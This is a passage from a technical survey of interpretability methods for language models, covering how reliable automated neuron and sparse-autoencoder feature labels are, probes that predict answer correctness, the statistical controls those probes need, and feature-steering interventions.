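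The labels also contain many mistakes. One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired in a sentence about a class every Wednesday and in one about Philadelphia, but not in one about grocery shopping on Thursday. Across the 300 neurons, the F1 score had a correlation of −0.1 with the original simulation score. All the neurons had high simulation scores, which would weaken any correlation, but there was no sign that a label scoring 0.95 was more reliable than one scoring 0.8.

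Vague wording adds to the difficulty. More than 30% of all the GPT-4 labels contain the phrase "related to". Another label, "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s", doesn't make clear whether the neuron should fire on 1995. Huang and colleagues left ambiguous sentences out of their test sets, so the error rates above exclude most such cases.

In their second test, the researchers checked whether the model uses the neurons for the labeled concept. Suppose a neuron is labeled "years". The researchers run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation. They then run it on "The year after 2023 is", replacing the neuron's activation with the recorded one. If the neuron encodes the year, the model should now answer 2001 instead of 2024. This is called an interchange intervention, and the score is the percentage of prompt pairs on which the output changes as expected.

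No single neuron had such an effect in any of their tasks, which included converting miles to kilometres, choosing a verb's tense and naming capitals, so they swapped groups of neurons instead. They compared three ways of choosing the group: by label, at random, and by how closely each neuron's activity tracked the concept in the test prompts. On most tasks, choosing by label did about as well as choosing at random. It did better for numbers, but still far worse than choosing by activity. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that tracked the concept most closely accounted for 80% of the layer's effect.

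The comparison with activity is important because concepts in GPT-2 XL are spread over many neurons, and that alone might have defeated any selection. It didn't, so the model had neurons with the right effects and the labels failed to pick them out. (Choosing by activity does have an unfair advantage, since it draws on the same prompts as the test.)

### Scoring a label on the outputs

An interchange intervention needs a task designed around the concept, which isn't practical for millions of features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use a more general test. They give the model three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", and let it generate up to 25 tokens for each while they hold the feature at a high value. They repeat this at four strengths, which gives 12 texts. They choose the strengths so that amplifying any feature changes the next-word probabilities by a similar amount. They then produce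 two more sets of 12 using randomly chosen features, and a judge model, GPT-4o mini, picks the set that matches the label. A random guess would be right one time in three. The comparison sets are needed because amplifying any feature tends to make the text odd, so the judge can't identify the right set by oddness alone.

They also tried writing labels from outputs in the first place. One method applies the logit lens to the feature's own direction v instead of to an activation:

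scores = W_U · norm(v)

A language model then writes a label from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring words. This method takes one matrix multiplication and no input text. The other method amplifies the feature on 32 random snippets of text and takes the label from the words whose scores change the most. It takes a little more compute, but it intervenes on the model.

The study covered about 12,000 SAE features and neurons in four models. Labels written from inputs did better on the sentence-writing test, labels written from outputs did better on the amplification test, and the margins were as large as 15–30%. Labels that combined all three sources of evidence usually did best on both. In Gemma-2 2B, a small open model, they beat the best single method by 6–10%.

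Each method was to some extent bound to do best on the test that matches it. A label made from the words that a feature promotes has an advantage when the judge reads text in which the model has been promoting those words. The low output scores are more informative. They reached only about 66% for features of the residual stream and 45–50% for MLP features. If the judge recognised the right set in some cases and guessed in the rest, it recognised about half of the sets for residual stream features and only about a fifth for MLP features.

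A good score on inputs doesn't guarantee a good score on outputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite a finding by Paulo and colleagues that several input-based scores correlated negatively with a measure based on interventions. This suggests that choosing the features with the best input scores could produce worse forecasts of outputs than ignoring the scores.

Comparing a feature's input label with its output label can be more useful than either label's score. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did this by hand for 100 SAE features whose labels had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23, the output label was a broader version of the input label. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. One MLP feature fired on references to political events and promoted words about days, weeks and months.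 It plausibly helps the model write when an event took place, which neither label describes.

Output-based labels also helped find inputs that activate "dead" features, which are SAE features that never activate on any text in the researchers' dataset. By writing prompts based on the words these features promote, Gur-Arieh and colleagues activated 62% of the dead residual-stream features they tried and 9.1% of the dead MLP features. Most of the successful prompts consisted of the marker that opens a text followed by a single word. This suggests that a feature can seem to have no function because the dataset lacks text that activates it.

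Amplification also has a weakness, because a direction's effect can depend on how much of it is added. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that produces four different task behaviours at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer for one task but, when added together, steer for an unrelated third. These results show that a label can be right at one strength and wrong at another, which is a problem for amplification tests because they often use strengths far above those the feature reaches by itself. Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, so they don't show that ordinary features behave this way.

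Removing a feature avoids extreme values, but it requires more carefully chosen prompts. The model has to be about to say something related to the label, or the removal will change nothing. For example, "I think" would be a poor prompt for testing a "coffee" feature this way.

### Mislabeled features in Llama 3.1

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested published SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Many behaved as their labels suggest. One labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" activated on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Other labels were wrong in ways that a check against random text would probably miss.

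| Label | What Ronge and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| "references to coffee" | Fires on the token "coff", including in "coffin" |
| "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts" | Fires on "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals" |
| "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" | Also fires on exposure in photography |
| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | Fires on "cup of poison", but not on "coffee" alone |
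| "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" | Fires on more than 96% of all tokens |

The last row shows why a label needs both high precision and high recall. The feature probably fires on nearly every mention of climate change, which would give the label high precision, but it also fires on almost everything else, so the label's recall is low.

The coffin case also shows that outputs can reveal what a feature responds to. Ronge and colleagues gave the model a sentence about a funeral at which five people "lowered the", and it continued with "coffin". When they strongly suppressed the feature, the model wrote "casket" instead. It kept the meaning but changed the spelling, as one would expect if the feature stands for a string of letters. If the researchers had tested only sentences about drinks, they might have concluded that they were suppressing the concept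 of coffee.

Two other features, in layers 6 and 19, have exactly the same label as the coffin feature, "references to coffee", but they fire on different words and affect the output differently. Labels did not distinguish features much better within a layer. Layer 18 has five coffee features, and for each one the researchers chose ten terms that fit its label specifically. The feature with the matching label gave the strongest response for only two of the five sets. Ronge and colleagues picked their cases by hand and lacked the resources for a representative sample, so these results don't show how common mislabeling is. They do mean that a forecast based on a label alone is risky until someone has tested that feature.

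Neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts are a further problem. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeuronScope* that methods that write a label in a single pass struggle with them. An example from Shone and Dunlap suggests that the difficulty sometimes comes from looking only at inputs. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The prompts have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to say "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. The neuron's automated label, which describes when it activates, doesn't mention John.

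Shone and Dunlap found the word by reading the neuron's output vector w with the J-lens. This neuron's activation is negative whenever it contributes, so it moves the residual stream in the direction opposite to w, and a researcher who read w without checking the sign would get the wrong words. They report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated inputs may therefore have fairly consistent outputs.

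Activity in the "John" neuron is a good reason to forecast "John", but it reveals little about what the model knows. The neuron contributes the same word whether the prompt is about a piece of software or an evangelist. Any knowledge that the Gospel's author was called John must be in whatever activates the neuron on that prompt. A label that describes only what activates the neuron, or only the word it contributes, leaves out half of the connection between the prompt and the name.

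### The 2026 debate over readable neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that makes a much broader claim for neurons and argues that the field gave up on them too early. He had started the OpenAI labeling project, which found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. His new estimates come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a recent open model, and treat the positive and negative activations of each neuron as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function and about 7% have two related functions. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

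Cammarata explains this by saying that neurons grow outwards from one meaning to adjacent ones. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He also describes a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to have unrelated functions. It was often detecting that "boat" came next, which his tool had missed because it analysed only the preceding text. He acknowledges how much the 90% figure depends on judgement, especially about how weak an activation must be to be ignored and what counts as one thing.

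The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is more directly about prediction. AI agents ran experiments on neurons in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote descriptions of the neurons. From a description alone, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage when the alternatives were random text. Models could also use the descriptions to write text on which the neurons fired more strongly than on anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

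A further test connects the descriptions to the model's output. Tigges and colleagues disabled a neuron and measured how much the model's prediction error rose. They then had a model simulate the neuron's activations token by token from its description, and measured how much of the increase the simulated values reversed. For strong activations, they reversed 73% of what a perfect simulation could. If disabling a neuron raised the error by 0.10 and a perfect simulation could undo all of it, these simulations would undo 0.073. This test is a considerable improvement on correlation scores, because mistakes lower the score more where the model depends on the neuron.

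All three results are still about when a neuron fires and how strongly. In the repair test, the simulated activation multiplies the neuron's real output vector, so the model gets the right effect even if the description doesn't mention it. For the "John" neuron, a description that mentioned only password tools and Gospels could score well even if no one could predict "John" from it.

Even with 95% accuracy, a judge can be wrong about most of the passages it flags if the neuron rarely fires. Suppose the neuron fires in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong about 5% of passages of either kind. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 on which the neuron fires and wrongly flag 4,995 others, so the neuron would fire on fewer than 2% of the flagged passages. Harder negatives, such as "coffin" rather than random text, could also lower the accuracy itself.

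Four days after the Goodfire paper, testingthewaters (2026) replied with *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It asks which prompts and documents the results came from, since the point of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The post suggests testing on gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), system prompts, and sequences with a new pattern that the model must learn as it goes. It also asks whether an explanation predicts behaviour better than reading the prompt does, the baseline that the invented "France" feature failed to beat. The post reports no experiments, so it gives no evidence that the descriptions would fail. But a neuron's description is based on a particular set of contexts, and a high score on similar contexts doesn't show how well the description would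 predict behaviour in different ones.

Others questioned whether the findings would hold for other models. Tigges and colleagues had found that disabling the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to limit the loss to the same rise. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, nobody could read 286,000 labels to predict one token. An automated method would have to combine them, and that method would need testing too.

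inneratom-ai raises another possibility about models like Goodfire's, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. In two such models, the neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router had sent them. Sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent order came from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model that Goodfire used, and thinks the result there could differ. The post doesn't test any labels either; a study of Cammarata's 90% is still to come.

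The gap between the 2023 audit and the 2026 results could have several causes. The models are newer, agents that run experiments write better labels than a single pass over some excerpts, and the tests are different. Running Huang and colleagues' two tests on the new descriptions would help separate these causes. Their search for strings that activate a neuron but don't fit its label would be a harder test than a comparison with random text.

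There is some evidence on whether neurons provide information beyond the text itself. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by both what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output, without training anything on labeled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, though classifiers trained on labeled examples usually did better still. The same approach steered models about as well as trained methods did, which is more relevant to whether a label can predict what a model will say.

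## Probes that predict whether an answer will be correct, and the controls they need

The tests so far start with a word or a label and check whether the model's output fits it. Researchers can also start with the output by having a model answer thousands of questions, grading the answers, and searching the activations for anything that predicts the grades. But many things correlate with correct answers, and a probe will use any of them that the activations encode.

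### Fitting a probe to graded answers

Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 truth probe, which later failed on negated sentences, learned from statements that people had labeled true or false. Many later studies instead train probes on the model's own graded answers, so the probe predicts whether that model will answer a question correctly rather than whether a statement such as "Paris is the capital of France" is true. This training data is also closer to the text the probe will be used on. *PARALLAX* (2026), a test of methods for detecting hallucinations (fluent but false output), warns that a probe trained on text supplied to the model can get its predictions backwards when the model writes its own.

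To build such a probe, researchers put each question to the model and save the activation h at a chosen layer and token. They compare the model's answer with a reference answer and record a grade c, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. They then fit the probe on some of the questions and score it on the rest. A common choice is logistic regression, which turns w·h + b into a probability p between 0 and 1 and picks w and b to minimise

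L = −(1/n) Σ [c log p + (1 − c) log(1 − p)]

over the n training answers. If p is 0.9, a correct answer adds about 0.11 to the sum and a wrong one adds 2.30, so confident mistakes cost the most. Researchers usually add a penalty on the size of w, because a vector with thousands of coordinates can otherwise fit accidents of the training questions. The language model itself stays the same throughout, and nobody changes an activation. These studies are purely correlational.

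### Predicting correctness from the question alone

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, saved the activation at the last token of the question, before the model had produced any of its answer. They used six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and a probe even simpler than logistic regression. It needs only the average activation for questions the model got right, μ₁, and for those it got wrong, μ₀:

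w = μ₁ − μ₀, score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. With invented averages of (4, 3) and (1, −1), w is (3, 4) and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). An activation of (3.5, 3) then scores 11/5, or 2.2, on the "correct" side.

They fitted the direction on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and tested it on TriviaQA and five other sets. One baseline was the model's stated confidence from 0 to 100%. The other, called an assessor, did not use the model's activations. It predicted the grades from a numerical summary of the question's text made by a separate OpenAI model. The table gives the range of AUC-ROC over the six models.

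| Test questions | Direction | Text-only assessor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

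The direction transfers well to other factual questions and to sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?". It fails on word problems that take several steps, and more training data didn't help. This may be because success on them depends on steps the model hasn't written yet. Training on about 160 questions was enough for robust performance, and training on 2,560 worked as well as using the full set of 48,540.

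On TriviaQA itself, though, the assessor beat the direction for five of the six models. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues argue that the assessor relies on cues in the question's wording that don't carry over to other datasets, while the direction reflects the model's own competence. The transfer results favour the direction, but they don't show that it contains information the question lacks. An assessor trained on sums could presumably learn that sums with larger numbers are harder.

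Some models answered "I don't know" to some questions even though the prompt asked for a definite answer, and those questions scored lowest along the direction. This suggests the direction tracks something like confidence, which can be high even when the answer is wrong.

### Predicting what the model will do

*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025) used a linear probe to predict which option Llama 3.1 8B would choose in a multiple-choice question, whether or not that option was correct. The probe read the activation at the last token of the prompt, at layer 18 of 32, before the model wrote an explanation and then chose an option.

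The probe's accuracy varied widely between datasets, so Ashok and May let it abstain, using ideas from conformal prediction, a method for turning a classifier's scores into predictions with a known error rate. Suppose researchers have 99 examples that the classifier has not trained on and whose true classes they know. For each, they compute one minus the probability that the classifier gave the true class, and they take the 90th smallest of these values as a cut-off. For a new example, they compute the same value for every class and keep the classes whose values are no higher than the cut-off. If the new example comes from the same source as the other 99, the value for its true class is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so they have at least a 90% chance of keeping that class. This holds even for a poor classifier, though they will keep more classes.

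Ashok and May used a slightly different rule. They looked for the lowest confidence threshold such that the probe was right on at least 90% of the validation examples above it. Below the threshold, the probe abstains and the model writes its explanation as usual. On the multiple-choice datasets, the probe made a prediction for 37% of questions on average. The standard guarantee can't cover this rule, because a method that keeps no class for 63% of questions can't keep the right one for 90% of them. The 90% is better understood as accuracy on the validation examples where the probe made a prediction. It should roughly hold for similar questions, but there is no guarantee for different ones.

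Across 27 classification datasets, skipping the explanation whenever the probe was confident reduced computation by 65% on average and accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. On a set of malicious and harmless requests, a probe made predictions about whether the model would refuse for 83% of requests, and over 90% of those predictions were correct. Probes for low-confidence answers typically made predictions for only about 4% of questions.

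Ashok and May's probes did little better than chance at predicting whether the model would choose a wrong option. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. A refusal is a decision by the model, so its activations must encode it somewhere, but correctness depends on how the output relates to the world, which the model need not represent. In that study, activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over the best prompt-only baseline, which is within the noise. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) likewise found that probes predicted the model's chosen option more accurately than the correct one.

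The question format may partly explain the difference between this result and the scores of 0.8 on trivia. A model can pick the right option on a multiple-choice question by luck, which makes the grades noisier, so Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided such questions. In Ashok and May's set-up, the model also wrote an explanation after the probe had made its prediction, and the explanation could change the outcome.

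### Error signals in the answer

Once the model has written an answer, a probe can use the answer's tokens as well as the question's. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let four models answer freely and compared probes at different tokens. Probes worked best at the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence that names the capital of Connecticut and goes on to describe the city. For Mistral 7B Instruct on TriviaQA, the AUC-ROC was 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.71 at the last token of the response and 0.85 at the exact answer. On mathematics questions, it was 0.72, 0.74 and 0.92 at the same positions. Output probabilities at the exact answer predicted correctness less well, with an AUC-ROC of at most 0.75 on TriviaQA and 0.71 on mathematics.

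When trained on one task, these probes worked on another only if the two needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. Otherwise they did no better than the model's output probabilities, and sometimes did worse. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode several distinct notions of truth.

Other studies found a similar pattern in the directions themselves. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed directions from school science questions, biology questions and questions that invite popular misconceptions. These directions were nearly at right angles in two of the three small models they compared. The researchers also take this to mean that the model represents different kinds of correctness separately. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that directions from their smaller datasets were mostly at right angles too, but concluded that some directions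 capture whatever happens to go with correct answers in one dataset. The angles alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Knowledge, easy questions and famous subjects

A probe could score 0.8 on general knowledge questions for several reasons. The model may have the answer, and the probe may be detecting a trace of it. The probe may also be detecting that the question is easy or that its subject is famous. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' direction gave the birth years of Albert Einstein and Charles Darwin some of its highest scores among correct answers. It also gave a high score to the question about A. A. Milne, where the model was wrong by ten years. Finally, the probe may have learned the task itself. With enough capacity and labeled examples, it can learn a pattern that predicts the grades from whatever the activations retain of the question, even if the language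 model doesn't use that pattern.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tried to separate whether an answer is true from whether the model is recalling something about the subject. A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is wrong, but it is drawing on an association, because Obama and Chicago often appear together in its training text. When it names a city for someone it has no information about, it has nothing to recall. Both are errors, but the first may look much like correct recall in the model's internal states.

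Cheang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 incomplete sentences built from Wikidata facts and had the models complete them. For each error, they blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how far the output probabilities moved. They called the error associated if the probabilities moved further than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. They then trained separate detectors to tell each kind of error from correct answers. The detectors' AUC-ROCs for Llama were as follows.

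| Detector | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The page-view count in the last row, which involves no access to the model, detected unassociated errors almost as well as the probes did. Much of a probe's success on such errors could therefore come from tracking how famous the subject is. Associated errors made up only 16% of Llama's errors, so a probe can miss many of them and still have a good overall score. The share rose to about 29% among the most popular subjects, which people are likely to ask about.

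Some of the contrast comes from the design, because Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors by how much the output depended on the subject and then tested detectors that may respond to the same thing. They acknowledge this for attention, and they point out that a separate intervention, corrupting the activations on the subject's name, also affected associated errors and correct answers similarly. Their conclusion that internal states *mainly* reflect recall seems right, but it leaves room for a weak signal of truth, since 0.69 is well above chance.

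Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* that training on ordinary grades lets probes exploit features such as the answer's length. To prevent this, they add the word "True" or "False" after each answer and train the probe to predict whether that word agrees with the grade. Correct and wrong answers each appear equally often with each word, so neither the answer nor the added word alone is enough to predict whether they agree. In three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, probes trained this way on TriviaQA scored 0.68–0.74 on one new dataset and 0.57–0.68 on another. They beat conventional probes in five of the six comparisons on new datasets, although the conventional probes did better on TriviaQA in two of the three models.

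However, the balancing removes less than it seems to. Suppose 70% of short answers are correct and 30% of long ones. A probe could predict agreement for short answers followed by "True" and long answers followed by "False", and it would be right 70% of the time while using only the answer's length. A probe could use fame in the same way. A non-linear probe can learn such a rule by itself, and the best results came from non-linear probes. The linear probes scored lower (0.61–0.71 on TriviaQA), but they may be better evidence, because a linear probe can use the combination of an answer's properties and the word that follows only if the activations already contain it in a simple form. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) argues that simple probes are enough, which Bhandari and colleagues dispute.

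*PARALLAX* provides some further support for probes. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, output probabilities barely separated true from false answers (0.54), while the best probe reached 0.729. The errors on this set probably resemble associated errors, and the probe's score is close to Cheang and colleagues' 0.69. Azaria and Mitchell's method also scored above chance, but five newer detectors did not.

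### Baselines that see only the text, and held-out subjects

A text-only baseline shows how much of a probe's score the wording could explain, but a weak baseline can underestimate this. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicted whether an answer would be correct from the first 48 tokens of a response, before the model had stated any answer. Activations gave an AUC-ROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier based on word counts and 0.515 for simple surface features. A fine-tuned language model given the same text was a stronger baseline than either, and the paper concludes that, across questions, activations don't outperform every predictor that uses the visible text.

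It did find a remaining signal between two answers to the same question. This comparison is especially useful because the question's difficulty and the subject's fame are the same for both answers, so neither can explain the difference. (The wording of the answers still can, for instance if one of them sounds hesitant.)

Researchers can also test a probe on deliberately misleading wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this with probes that predict which capability a request calls for, rather than whether the answer will be right. On ordinary requests, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored 94% and a word-count baseline scored 83%. On 220 requests with deceptive wording, the probe fell to 60% and the baseline to 39%. The probe also relied on wording, but less than the baseline did. A similar test for correctness would need easy questions that look hard and hard ones that look easy.

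If questions about Einstein appear in both the training and test sets, a probe can improve its test score by memorising that the model does well on Einstein. To rule this out, researchers have to put all questions about a subject on the same side of the split. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which predicts how a model will react to altered steps in its reasoning, uses a similar control and keeps all the altered versions of a question together. Splitting them across the two sets changed the results by no more than 2 percentage points, so leakage between the sets mattered little in that case. It could matter more for factual questions about a few thousand people.

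A probe tested on held-out subjects may still be predicting correctness from fame, because a probe that has learned to detect famous people in general will also detect ones it wasn't trained on. Ruling this out requires correct and incorrect answers about equally famous subjects.

### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang proposed a test for whether a probe has learned the task itself in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They worked on properties such as parts of speech, where a probe could do well by memorising that "walk" is usually a verb. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains how to build the control. Researchers assign every distinct word a random part of speech and then relabel the whole text accordingly, so that "walk" might be a preposition every time it appears. Only memorisation can solve this task. They train the same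 kind of probe on it and compute what Barez and colleagues give as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose one probe scores 97% on the real task and 90% on the control, and another scores 96% and 60%. The second probe's selectivity, the difference between its two scores, is 36 points, compared with 7 for the first. Its result is therefore much better evidence about the activations, despite the slightly lower accuracy. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is one reason researchers often prefer linear probes.

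Control tasks have also drawn criticism. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they are unnaturally simple and reward pure memorisation, because a word like "love", which can be a noun or a verb in real text, has a single label in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes used activations from a random network instead of a trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends partly on the activations, although the method assumes that it measures only the probe.

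The obvious control for a correctness probe is to give each subject a random grade so that, for example, every answer about Einstein counts as wrong and every answer about Milne counts as right. If the same subjects appear in training and testing, the probe's score on these random grades shows how much it can gain by memorising subjects. If the test subjects are new, the score should be close to chance, so the control adds little beyond what holding out subjects already achieves.

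### Random networks

In another test, researchers keep the real labels but give the model random weights, so that it can't have learned anything, and repeat the whole analysis. If the result hardly changes, it can't be evidence of what the model learned in training.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, both as released and with randomised weights. A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers scored each label by how well it identified the tokens on which its feature fires. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. The scores fell to around chance when the researchers fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word.

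A random network still turns the same word into much the same starting vector each time, which probably explains the result. An SAE can therefore find a feature for "coffee" in such a network, and a label will describe it well. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to fire on one or a few distinct tokens, whereas features from trained networks fired on a wider variety in later layers. A good label score shows that a feature fires in a pattern we can describe, but that pattern may come from the text rather than from anything the network learned.

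Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead. They fixed parts of it at random values, or kept them close to random starting values, and trained the rest on real activations. These versions scored 0.87 on labeling, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of how well single features match known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test that edits facts by changing features. The trained parts may account for much of this performance, so these SAEs contain more learned structure than a random network. But the scores are clearly weak evidence that the learned directions are the right ones. In artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of them while accounting for 71% of the variance.

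A random network can't answer questions, so for a correctness probe, researchers would have to keep the trained model's grades and read only the activations from the random network. If a probe on those activations predicted the grades as well as a probe on the trained model's activations, it would be relying on the words of the question. The test would therefore be a kind of text-only baseline that doesn't need a second language model.

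### Searching many layers and features

Researchers usually try many probes and report the best. If they test 40 layers at 20 token positions, they run 800 tests, and about 40 would pass at the 5% significance level even if no activation were related to correctness. Testing SAE features can involve many more tests. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs for Gemma 2 2B have 73,728 features, of which about 74 would pass by chance even at the 0.1% level.

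The simplest remedy is to choose the layer on one set of questions and report the score on another. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 trivia questions only for choosing the layer. Bhandari and colleagues chose theirs on validation data and kept the same layer for every test. Their scores for Gemma 2 2B were 0.81 on the validation data and 0.76 on the test questions. Part of that drop may come from differences between the two sets, but it does suggest that the score used to choose a layer can be too high.

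Researchers can test whether a score is significant by shuffling the grades. Bhandari and colleagues shuffled them 1,000 times and counted how often a shuffled score matched the real one. When researchers have searched for the best layer or feature, they can repeat the entire search after each shuffle and compare the real best score with the best scores from the shuffled data. This corrects only for luck, so a feature that tracks fame would still pass easily, because its relation to the grades is real.

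### The dead salmon and explanations as estimates

In 2009, researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while scanning its brain. A standard analysis found spots whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem and several worse ones, and that researchers should treat an explanation of a model as a statistical estimate. The explanation then needs a margin of error and a comparison with specific alternatives.

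The proposal includes a test based on random networks. Researchers repeat the analysis on B networks with random weights and compute

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even this few can give a significant result. The paper applied the test to probes on BERT, an older language model, that predict whether a film review is positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 random networks. The words themselves, passed through random layers, were enough for most of the score. BERT may still represent something about sentiment, and its later layers did show a growing advantage over the random networks.

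The same test supports the claim that training added some geographical information to the small model Pythia 160M, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest. A probe on the model predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones.

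Even after correcting for chance, several incompatible explanations may fit the same evidence equally well, which the paper considers the deeper problem. It asks researchers to specify which questions an explanation should answer, which explanations they will consider, and how they will measure error. If more than one explanation has the lowest possible error, the evidence doesn't distinguish between them, and more data of the same kind won't help. One objection is that better methods would fix these failures without this framework. The paper responds that many of the fixes so far, including random baselines and limits on a probe's capacity, are statistical remedies introduced one at a time. It exempts exploratory work from these requirements, since such work is meant to produce hypotheses rather than test them.

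A probe that detects recall and a probe that detects truth will give almost the same predictions on a dataset where nearly all of the model's errors concern subjects it has no information about. More testing on that dataset won't tell them apart. Adding errors like "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace separates them, because the recall probe should rate such answers as highly as correct ones. Cheang and colleagues' 0.69 measures how well a probe still predicts correctness when the dataset includes those errors.

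## Changing a feature and checking the output

A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, as with the nesting depth in the bracket-matching transformers. To test whether a model uses a feature, researchers change the activation while the model runs and check whether the output changes as they predicted. For example, they might predict that replacing the "France" feature with a "China" feature will change the answer from "Paris" to "Beijing".

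### Steering, ablation and interchange

If v is a direction of length 1, such as the direction of an SAE feature, the dot product v·h measures how much of the feature the activation h contains. Steering adds a chosen amount α of v to h, and ablation removes the amount h already contains. An interchange intervention, which Huang and colleagues used on groups of neurons, sets the feature to its value on a second input, called the source. The table shows all three for the invented activation h = (5, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), which give v·h = 3, with α = 2 and a feature value of 8 on the source activation h_s.

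| Intervention | New activation | Result | Amount of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | h + αv | (6.2, 1.6) | 5 |
| Ablation | h − (v·h)v | (3.2, −2.4) | 0 |
| Interchange | h + (v·h_s − v·h)v | (8, 4) | 8 |

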